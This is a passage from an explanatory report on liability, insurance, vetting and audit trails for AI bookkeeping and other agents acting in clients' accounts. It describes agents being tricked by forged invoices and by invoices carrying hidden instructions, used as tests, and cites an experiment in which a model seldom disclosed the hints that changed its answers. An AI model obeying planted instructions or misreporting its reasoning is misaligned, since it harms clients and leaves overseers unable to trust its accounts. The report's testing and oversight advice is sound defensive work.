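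If the bank refuses a refund and can't recover the money, who pays depends on the contracts. Suppose the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees, or £4,000, and the vendor accepts that it broke its contract. The firm's insurance pays up to £250,000, but the firm pays the first £5,000 of a claim (the excess). If the insurer pays the firm's claim, it also keeps whatever the vendor pays, because insurers in England can usually do so until they have recovered what they paid out.

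| Terms | Café loses | Firm pays | Insurer pays | Vendor pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm liable in full; policy covers AI | £0 | £5,000 | £51,000 | £4,000 |
| Firm liable in full; policy excludes AI | £0 | £56,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| Firm's liability capped at £20,000; policy covers AI | £40,000 | £5,000 | £11,000 | £4,000 |
| Firm's liability capped at £20,000; policy excludes AI | £40,000 | £16,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
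| Café 25% to blame; policy covers AI | £15,000 | £5,000 | £36,000 | £4,000 |
| Firm was careful and broke no promise | £60,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The vendor never pays more than a fifteenth of the loss. If the AI exclusion applies and the firm has no cap of its own, the firm pays £56,000, which is more than 15 years of fees if the café pays it £300 a month. A small firm may not have that much. If it can find only £14,000, including the vendor's £4,000, the café is left £46,000 short even though it won its claim.

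The firm's own £20,000 cap has to be reasonable too, if it is in the firm's standard terms. A court would consider whether the firm could have insured itself, and a firm with £250,000 of cover would have trouble justifying a £20,000 cap.

The firm's duty is usually just to be careful, and a careful firm can still be fooled by a very good forgery. In the last row, the café therefore bears the loss, which may seem unfair because it did nothing wrong either. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such claims if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents create. A café that wants more protection needs a stronger promise in its engagement letter, such as the one about approved invoices.

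The limits matter more when the same fraud works on several clients. If the agent paid the same forger £60,000 from each of five clients' accounts, the total loss would be £300,000. The vendor's cap usually covers all claims in the year together, so the vendor would still pay £4,000. An insurer that treated the five payments as one claim would charge the firm one excess but pay no more than £250,000 in total.

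### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

In the simplest case, the insurer pays £51,000 if the policy covers AI, and the firm pays it if the policy doesn't. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions cover, pays when a client claims that a professional's mistake caused a loss. Many policies don't mention AI, so a claim about an agent's work may be covered because nothing excludes it. In Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure*, Ed Ambrose, RSA's UK head of professional indemnity, said insurers were exposed to generative AI risks they hadn't priced.

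Some American insurers now exclude AI from their cover. Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors?* reports that a standard set of AI exclusions for general liability policies became available in January 2026. These matter less to bookkeepers, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property. The same site describes a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley that also applies to errors and omissions policies, and removes cover for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, that could include a claim over a forged invoice that a bookkeeper paid by hand, if the forger used AI to produce it. The site specialises in insuring agents, so it stands to gain from gaps in ordinary cover. Insurers can also choose whether to use these exclusions, so their existence doesn't show that many accountants' policies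 contain them.

Other insurers instead advertise cover for claims involving AI. Accountancy Insurance tells Australian accountants in *PI that keeps up with your risks* that its policy is designed to cover claims about their use of AI tools, including claims that they relied on output they shouldn't have trusted. Simon Mantell of the broker Lockton, quoted in ifa's *What are the impacts of AI on professional indemnity insurance?*, expects insurers to ask more questions. He thinks the main issue is whether they will accept that work delivered with AI is still the professional service they agreed to insure.

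A firm can lose cover for work it has already done. Professional indemnity policies normally pay for claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened, and Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that claims can arrive long after the incident. If an agent misreads a tax rule in 2026 and HMRC notices in 2028, a claim made that year falls under the firm's 2028 policy. If the insurer added an AI exclusion in 2027 and kept it, the firm would have no cover for the mistake, even though the work was insured at the time. Accountants whose professional body requires a minimum standard of cover may have some protection from this, but unregulated bookkeepers have none.

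UK firms must also tell the insurer about anything important to the risk, which probably includes an agent that can make payments. If a firm innocently fails to mention the agent, and the insurer would have charged £2,000 instead of £1,500 had it known, the insurer can pay only three-quarters of the claim. On the forged invoice, that would cut its payment to the firm from £55,000 to £41,250. Insurers also ask about ordinary precautions. A checklist for Scottish accountants in ICAS's *When things go wrong in practice*, written with the broker Marsh, includes whether they have a robust way of verifying payment instructions. Phoning the supplier on a known number would have stopped both the forged invoice and the fraud on Coffee Capital.

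No court appears to have interpreted an AI exclusion in an accountant's insurance policy. One likely dispute is whether a loss "arises from" AI if the agent suggested the payment and a bookkeeper approved it.

### Proposals for fixing responsibility in a long chain

The loss in the worked example involves one agent. If that agent had relied on another company's receipt-checking agent, which relied on a third company's fraud database, the firm might not know whom to ask for its £4,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes how such chains weaken responsibility. Each agent follows any instruction that doesn't break an obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start passes down the chain unquestioned.

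One proposal is to set "liability firebreaks", fixed points in a chain of delegation where responsibility can't pass automatically to the next party. There, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person it works for to renew its authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for actions that can't be undone, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than for a draft or a flag in a database. On that basis, a bookkeeping agent could categorise a forged invoice freely, but would need somebody to take responsibility before paying it.

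In practice, the vendor would have to accept liability for its agent, and few vendors would do that at current prices. Suppose each of the firm's 80 clients has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing £60,000 to a forged invoice. The expected loss is £4,800 a year, which is more than the vendor's £4,000 fee. The vendor would have to more than double its price or refuse to let the agent make large payments. With a limit of £5,000 per payment and the same chance of one fraud, the expected loss falls to £400, which a vendor might well accept. Pontera's promise to reimburse savers, despite its exclusions, suggests that some companies will take on part of such a risk if it helps them sell.

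The value of a promise to accept all liability also depends on the company's ability to pay. A start-up with little money could offer unlimited cover, win customers from more cautious vendors and go bankrupt after the first large fraud. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would deal with this, but insurers that can't yet price the risk of bookkeepers using AI would have to price the risk of the agents themselves.

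A familiar problem with having the agent stop to ask is that people approve requests without reading them. Asking about 16,000 ledger entries a month would be hopeless, but payments to new suppliers are much rarer. If each client has three a month, the café owner gets three requests and can spot a kitchen supplier that the café has never used. The firm has to deal with 240 requests, which take eight hours a month at two minutes each.

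The request also needs to go to the right person. If the agent asks a bookkeeper, who approves the invoice because it looks genuine, the firm has taken responsibility without knowing whether the café ordered anything. If the agent asks the owner, who approves the forgery, the firm will argue that the café accepted the loss. That would be fair if the request showed the supplier, the amount and the new bank account, with a warning that nobody had verified them. An owner who saw only "1 payment awaiting approval" and pressed a button can reasonably dispute it.

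## How agents are vetted beforehand and checked afterwards

The bookkeeping firm could have tested whether its agent pays forged invoices before giving it access to the café's bank account. Most of the rules on choosing software cover whether the vendor keeps client data safe, which is important, but they don't include a test like this.

### What American tax firms have to check

In its June alert, OPR, the IRS's disciplinary office, told tax firms to vet AI tools from other companies before using them. It is unclear whether OPR meant this as a requirement or a recommendation, because Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use in tax* lists thorough vetting both among the things firms "must" do and among best practices.

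The alert is guidance, so the binding rule is still section 10.36 of Circular 230, which covers a firm's procedures. As quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments, the section also applies to owners who should know about a pattern of breaches and recklessly fail to correct it. An owner who keeps using an agent after it has got several returns wrong would therefore be harder to defend than one who only chose a poor agent.

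OPR gives few details on how to vet a tool, but it does say, in discussing written tax advice, that relying on an AI system's answer may be unreasonable if nobody can tell how the system reached it. A firm should therefore ask the vendor whether the agent can show which documents and tax rules it used.

The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* suggests keeping a register of risks, which a practice can also use to question vendors. For each risk, the practice works out how it would show up, assigns a control and picks an indicator to watch. For forged invoices, the control might be phoning the supplier on a known number, and the indicator might be how many payments went to new bank accounts without that call.

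The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule is binding on the bookkeeping firm, because eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002) counts a business that prepares income tax returns as a financial institution. Under section 314.4(f), the firm must take reasonable steps to choose service providers that can protect customer information, require them by contract to do so, and assess them periodically. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the rule's other duties, such as a written risk assessment, but not from these.

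The rule covers only part of the firm's work. It protects information about individuals who use a financial service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. That includes the café owner's own tax return, but probably not the ledger of a café that trades as a company. The rule defines a "service provider" as someone who serves the firm directly, so it may not cover the model supplier, which serves only the vendor. The firm has to assess how the provider protects information, so a vendor could pass even if its agent pays every forged invoice it receives.

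Firms under the rule also need a written security program. The IRS's *How to Be a Careful WlSP(er)* (2025) points small practices to a 28-page guide with a template, and warns that having no plan may breach their malpractice insurance terms. Clients can't sue under the Act behind the rule, but the bulletin cites a case against the credit agency Equifax in which a federal court in Georgia accepted the rule as a standard for judging negligence. A client whose records leaked through an unvetted vendor might use the same argument.

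### What HMRC expects of tax software

HMRC has written its guidance on generative AI mainly for the companies that make the software. It says products should tell users that they contain AI and what its limits are, and prompt users to check the results, especially where the tax rules are complicated, according to ICAEW's *HMRC sets expectations for AI in tax software* (2026). HMRC's *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you're a software developer* also recommends strong testing, continuous monitoring and version control.

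These expectations are not legal requirements, but a bookkeeping firm can use them to ask a vendor which version of the agent it will get, what the vendor tested that version on, and whether anyone will tell the firm before the agent changes.

HMRC doesn't endorse or approve any software developer or product, according to ICAS's *HMRC gives guidance to software developers on the use of AI*, so the firm can't rely on HMRC to answer those questions. A product's connection to HMRC shows that the two systems can exchange data, not that HMRC has checked the product's calculations.

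Stronger standards may come later. In a plan published on 26 March, HMRC (2026) says it wants software that calculates tax to be "demonstrably accurate" and tested before release against current law and customers' inputs. It also wants software to keep clear audit trails of what users and systems did. Software companies would have to fix errors promptly and report serious ones to HMRC.

The plan creates no enforceable requirements yet. HMRC expects to test draft standards with software companies until early 2027 and refine them in mid to late 2027, when it will also confirm a transition period. A firm buying an agent now probably can't rely on the standards before 2028.

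The standards will also apply only to software that connects to HMRC's systems through an API. If the agent works only in the ledger and the ledger company's product files the return, the agent could fall outside the standards even though it decided which costs the café deducted.

In Australia, the Tax Practitioners Board expects firms to carry out due diligence on AI tools, including ones they have built or modified themselves. By this it mainly means making sure that client information stays secure and that the firm complies with the Privacy Act. Elsewhere in the guidance, it suggests considering a tool's abilities and limits and whether it suits the task, which is closer to checking whether the agent does the work properly.

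| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Choose capable service providers, bind them by contract, assess them periodically | Binding, for individuals' information |
| Circular 230, section 10.36 | Adequate procedures in a firm's tax practice | Binding |
| OPR's June alert | Vet AI tools and document their use | Advisory |
| Tax Practitioners Board's statement | Due diligence on AI tools, documented checks | Advisory, but explains binding duties |
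| HMRC's guidance on generative AI | Testing, monitoring and human oversight by developers | Advisory |
| HMRC's stronger software standards | Proof of accuracy before release, audit trails | Planned, with details due in 2027 |

Marketing agencies and personal assistants generally have no professional rule of this kind. European data protection law requires businesses to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, but these guarantees again concern the data, not the quality of the bids or replies.

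### What a certificate shows

Vendors often answer questions about security by sending a SOC 2 report, which an independent accountant writes using criteria from the AICPA. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the vendor's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add other subjects, such as "processing integrity", which means that the system processes data completely and accurately.

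Suppose the agent's vendor has a perfect Type 2 report on security, and the accountant has confirmed that the vendor closes former employees' accounts, encrypts data and reviews new code before releasing it. When the forged invoice for kitchen equipment arrives, every control works, but the agent still pays the forger £60,000. It signs in with a valid token, reads the invoice over an encrypted connection and records the payment in a log.

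A report that covered processing integrity might help a little. But the accountant would test the system against the vendor's own commitments, and the vendor may have promised only that each payment goes out once and for the amount on the invoice.

The report is still worth reading, because a thief who gets into a vendor's systems can reach many clients, as the Drift case showed. The firm should check which period and product the report covers. It may leave out the model supplier. It usually also lists controls that the customer has to operate, such as limiting what each login can do, and a firm that doesn't read the report won't know it is responsible for them.

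ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and reviews how well its arrangements work. A certified vendor should be able to explain how it tests its agent. But the certificate applies to the management system and sets no maximum error rate for the product. A certified vendor could know that its agent misclassifies 13% of transactions, record the figure and accept it.

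In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents. It calls for independent testing for problems such as invented answers and unsafe use of tools, so it comes closer to addressing the forged invoice. However, a general test can't include the café's suppliers or the limits its owner has set. The company also sells insurance for agents, which gives it an interest in selling the standard. But insurers lose money when certified agents fail, so they have a reason to want the tests to be hard.

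### Testing an agent on the firm's own past work

The firm can run a test that no certifier can, because it knows how its bookkeepers handled last year's invoices and which invoices caused trouble. It could choose 120 of them, including some that the bookkeepers argued about, and add 30 traps, such as a duplicate, a bill from a familiar supplier with a new bank account, a bill for something nobody ordered, and an invoice with hidden instructions.

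During testing, the agent should work on a copy of the ledger that can't send real payments and doesn't contain the entries it has to produce, since it could otherwise look them up. For each invoice, someone records whether the agent paid it, refused it or asked a person. The ordinary invoices matter as much as the ones designed to trick it, because an agent that asked a person about every invoice would avoid every trap but save no time.

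A small test can show that an agent is bad much more easily than it can show that the agent is good. If the agent pays 4 of the 30 traps, the firm has enough evidence to reject it. If it pays none, its true failure rate on similar traps could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the agent would have to pass about 300 traps without a failure. The firm should therefore keep the phone call for new bank accounts even after a perfect score.

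Last year's answers may also be wrong. When the agent's answer differs from the ledger, a bookkeeper should recheck the documents before counting the difference as the agent's error. This could turn up old mistakes that the firm has to tell clients about, which is awkward but better than leaving them uncorrected.

In the United States, Section 7216 protects clients' tax information even during testing, so the firm may need clients' consent before it gives last year's papers to its vendor. The firm can test the agent on records from clients who have agreed, or on invented records that resemble real ones.

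After the test, the agent could spend a month suggesting entries for a few clients while bookkeepers continue to post them. This would show how well it handles new documents and how often it interrupts people. The contract should require the vendor to tell the firm about changes to the model or the agent's standing instructions, so that the firm knows when to repeat the traps.

### What an audit trail has to record

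Suppose the firm skipped all this and the agent paid the forged invoice. An entry reading "AI agent, payment, £60,000" wouldn't help anyone decide who should bear the loss. An *audit trail* has to show who or what did which action on which client's account, when, and on whose authority. A full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the payment |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
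| Client and account | The café, business current account |
| Human supervisor | The bookkeeper in charge of the café, by name |
| Agent and version | Bookkeeping agent 4.2, with the model version and the version of its standing instructions |
| Authority | Engagement letter, clause 6, "pay invoices you have approved"; token for this account only |
| Action | Paid £60,000 to "Harbour Kitchens", account ending 4471 |
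| Input relied on | Invoice 208, received by email on 13 October; bank details taken from the invoice; no matching order found |
| Approval | Café's owner, by phone, 10:40; screen showed the payee and amount, but no warning about the new account |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment; bank's reference number |

The input row shows how the fraud worked, since the forged invoice was the only source for the bank details. The approval row matters most in a dispute over who pays. The owner approved the payment, but the firm's software had found no order and didn't show the owner that result. Without that row, the firm could say that the owner had accepted the risk, and the owner would have trouble disproving it.

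An approval gives little protection if the payment can change afterwards. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's bank account that changes after someone has approved the invoice. The paper's system calculates a short code from the payer, payee, account, amount and other details, and ties the approval to that code. If one digit of the account number changes, the code no longer matches and the approval doesn't count.

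The system also sets money aside before each payment. Otherwise, two payments of £4,000 made at the same moment could each pass a check against a £5,000 daily limit. Blackburn and colleagues run ChainIT, which sells this technology, but a firm could ask any vendor for the same two features.

Nobody, including the agent, should be able to edit an entry later. If the bank recovers £20,000 in November, the software should add a new entry that refers to the first. The software should also record the payment itself instead of relying on the agent's description of what it did. An agent's explanation of its reasons is even weaker evidence. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in only about a quarter of the cases where they had changed its answer. Newer models may do so more often, but an investigator should use such explanations as leads and check them against the documents.

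The firm most needs its own audit trail when it uses the café's password, because the bank's records then show only the café. The trail shouldn't duplicate everybody's private information, though, so it can list invoices and payroll files by number instead of including copies.

### How long to keep the trail, and who may inspect it

Under section 30 of the 2024 conduct rules, Australian tax practitioners must keep records that correctly show the services they provided, or that someone provided on their behalf, to current and former clients. They generally have to keep these records for five years. The Tax Practitioners Board says that documenting each check of AI output will help practitioners meet this duty.

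If the café moves to another accountant, an Australian firm would therefore have to end the agent's access but keep the record of its work. If the only copy is in the vendor's product, the vendor may delete it when the firm cancels its subscription. The firm could avoid this by exporting the record every month.

UK tax inspectors may soon be able to examine software as well as figures. Section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 lets HMRC inspect computers that hold tax records. HMRC's *Draft Finance Bill Measures* would replace "any computer and any associated apparatus or material" with "anything". In an explanatory note, HMRC (2026) says the new wording is meant to include software logic and code, audit and transaction logs, and cloud systems.

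Under the change, anyone who "created, developed or produced" the thing HMRC is inspecting could also have to give reasonable help with the inspection. If HMRC were checking the café's return, it might then ask the agent's vendor to explain how the software came to treat the builder's bill as a repair.

The draft clause doesn't mention AI or give HMRC unrestricted access to chatbot conversations, according to IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026). HMRC says the clause only supports its existing powers to demand information, and that present safeguards, such as tribunal approval and rights of appeal where they apply, will continue.

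HMRC's proposed powers to inspect the software behind tax calculations aren't law yet. The government published them in draft on 13 July 2026 and closed its technical consultation on 7 September. Ingham reported in early November that the change should take effect in 2027 if Parliament passes the Finance Bill (*HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*, 2026).

Some software companies object. Recap (2026), which makes tax software for cryptocurrency owners, told HMRC that the measure was too broad, and says it built its product so that there is "nothing to hand over". This protects customers' privacy and leaves less for a thief to steal. But if the agent's vendor worked the same way, it couldn't help the firm reconstruct an error. UK companies usually have to keep tax records for six years, so the firm shouldn't leave the only record of what the agent did with a vendor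 that might keep logs for a month or not at all.

### Whether clients can see the trail

Clients can often already see part of what an agent did in their accounts. Ledger software usually keeps a history of each entry, and advertising platforms list changes to a campaign along with the login that made them. An advertiser could find, for example, that a login at its agency had changed a bid 300 times in one night. The history may not show whether an AI agent made the changes, what it had read, or whether anyone had approved them.

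The firm's own trail is harder for a client to get. Accountants normally own their internal working papers, so a client has no general right to them unless the contract grants one or the firm has to disclose them in a lawsuit. The engagement letter could require the firm to send the café a monthly list of what the agent did alone, with the full entry for any item the owner asks about. The firm would have to remove other clients' details, which is easy if it keeps a separate trail for each client.

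The café's barista may have a stronger right than the café does to find out what the agent looked at. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can generally find out when and why someone looked at their personal data, but not normally the names of the employees who looked. The court wasn't considering AI agents, but by the same reasoning the barista could probably ask when and why the agent had opened her payroll record. The firm can't answer her if its software records changes but not what the agent reads.

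There are good reasons not to show clients everything an agent does. A list of 200 routine entries a month would bore most café owners, and a detailed log could help a forger work out which payments nobody checks. A list limited to payments, messages to outsiders and changes to bank details would be more useful, since the owner can spot a supplier the café has never used.

### What firms do in practice

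The surveys of accountants cover written policies more than testing or audit trails. In the Financial Cents survey, only 13% of the firms using AI had a formal policy. Financial Cents sells practice software to accounting firms, but it has no obvious reason to make them look careless. OPR expects tax firms to have AI procedures, so many American ones probably fall short. The 13% doesn't show how many firms test agents, however, because a policy might only bar staff from pasting client data into a chatbot.

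Very few respondents let AI do routine work with only a spot-check, which suggests that most firms check more than a sample of the work, at least while agents are new to them. But respondents described their own habits, and few would want to admit that they skim.

Large firms vet tools more formally. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, reviewed how six of the largest audit firms approved automated tools, including ones with AI. The firms had processes for certifying a tool before auditors used it, but they generally didn't measure afterwards whether the tools had improved the audits. The review covered audit software, not agents in clients' accounts, but if firms with thousands of staff haven't measured the results, small firms probably haven't either.

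A small firm that prepares Americans' tax returns already needs a written security plan, and it could use the IRS template as a starting point. It could add a page listing each agent, the accounts it can access, its supervisor and the date of its last test. Marketing agencies could use the same page, with a spending limit for each advertiser.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Requiring a person to check an agent's work helps only if the person notices what is wrong. The best measurements of how well people do this come from other kinds of work, and they aren't very encouraging.

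In 1999, Raymond Panko asked students to look for errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, a task close to bookkeeping. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. Experienced bookkeepers might do better, but the students knew there were errors to find, whereas a bookkeeper checking a usually reliable agent may not expect any.

Advice from a machine can make people worse at a task they know well. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. If bookkeepers behave at all similarly, a firm shouldn't have its newest junior check the agent.

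Errors in an expensive report can also get past several readers. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte Australia that contained an invented quotation from a judge and references to reports that didn't exist. An outside academic drew attention to the errors, and Thomson Reuters notes that the firm reportedly agreed to a partial refund. This is a single case, and nobody counts the AI errors that reviewers catch, so we can't tell from it how often review fails.

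Sampling is also less effective when reviewers miss errors. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who notices only 63% of the errors they see has about an 85% chance of finding one in a sample of 300, compared with 95% for a reviewer who notices every error. For a sample of 50, the chance falls from about 40% to 27%.

The firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. If the owner adds 20 wrong entries to a test copy of the month's ledger and the reviewer finds 12, the catch rate is 60%. If the reviewer also found 9 real errors, there were probably about 15 in total, and the firm should look for the other 6. The estimate is rough, because 20 is a small number and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. But the test takes little effort, and a reviewer who knows that some errors are planted is likely to read more carefully.

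The way the software presents the agent's work may also affect the check. A bookkeeper who sees "repair, 98% confident" is likely to agree. If the software shows only the builder's invoice at first, the bookkeeper has to think about the bill and choose a category before comparing it with the agent's. This takes longer, so the firm might do this only for tax judgements and large payments.

### Whether a small firm can afford this

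The vendor pays for the SOC 2 report and any certificates, which make up much of the security evidence, so the bookkeeping firm only has to read them. Testing and review take more of the firm's time. Suppose it spends 30 hours on choosing and testing the agent, 8 hours on a shorter test every quarter, and 10 hours a month on checking a sample of 300 entries. That is 182 hours in the first year, which at $60 an hour costs $10,920, or about $11 a month for each of the 80 clients. The firm would also spend about 107 hours reading tax returns, but it ought to do that whether or not it uses an agent.

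The agent could easily save more time than this. Cutting just ten seconds from the handling of each of the 16,000 monthly transactions would save about 44 hours a month, or 533 a year. The net saving is smaller if reviewers find many errors, since somebody has to correct them, and much smaller if the vendor releases a new version every fortnight and the firm repeats the full test each time.

A bookkeeper with five clients would need almost as many hours to choose and test an agent as the firm with 80, so the time spent per client would be far higher. Professional bodies could help by maintaining a shared set of invented invoices and traps and publishing how each agent performed. Vendors might train their agents on the published traps, so the bodies would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

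A personal assistant with a £20 subscription won't read a SOC 2 report or build a test set, but can still ask the employer first, let the agent draft replies without sending them, and look through the sent folder every day. If these steps take longer than answering the mail by hand, the agent isn't worth connecting.
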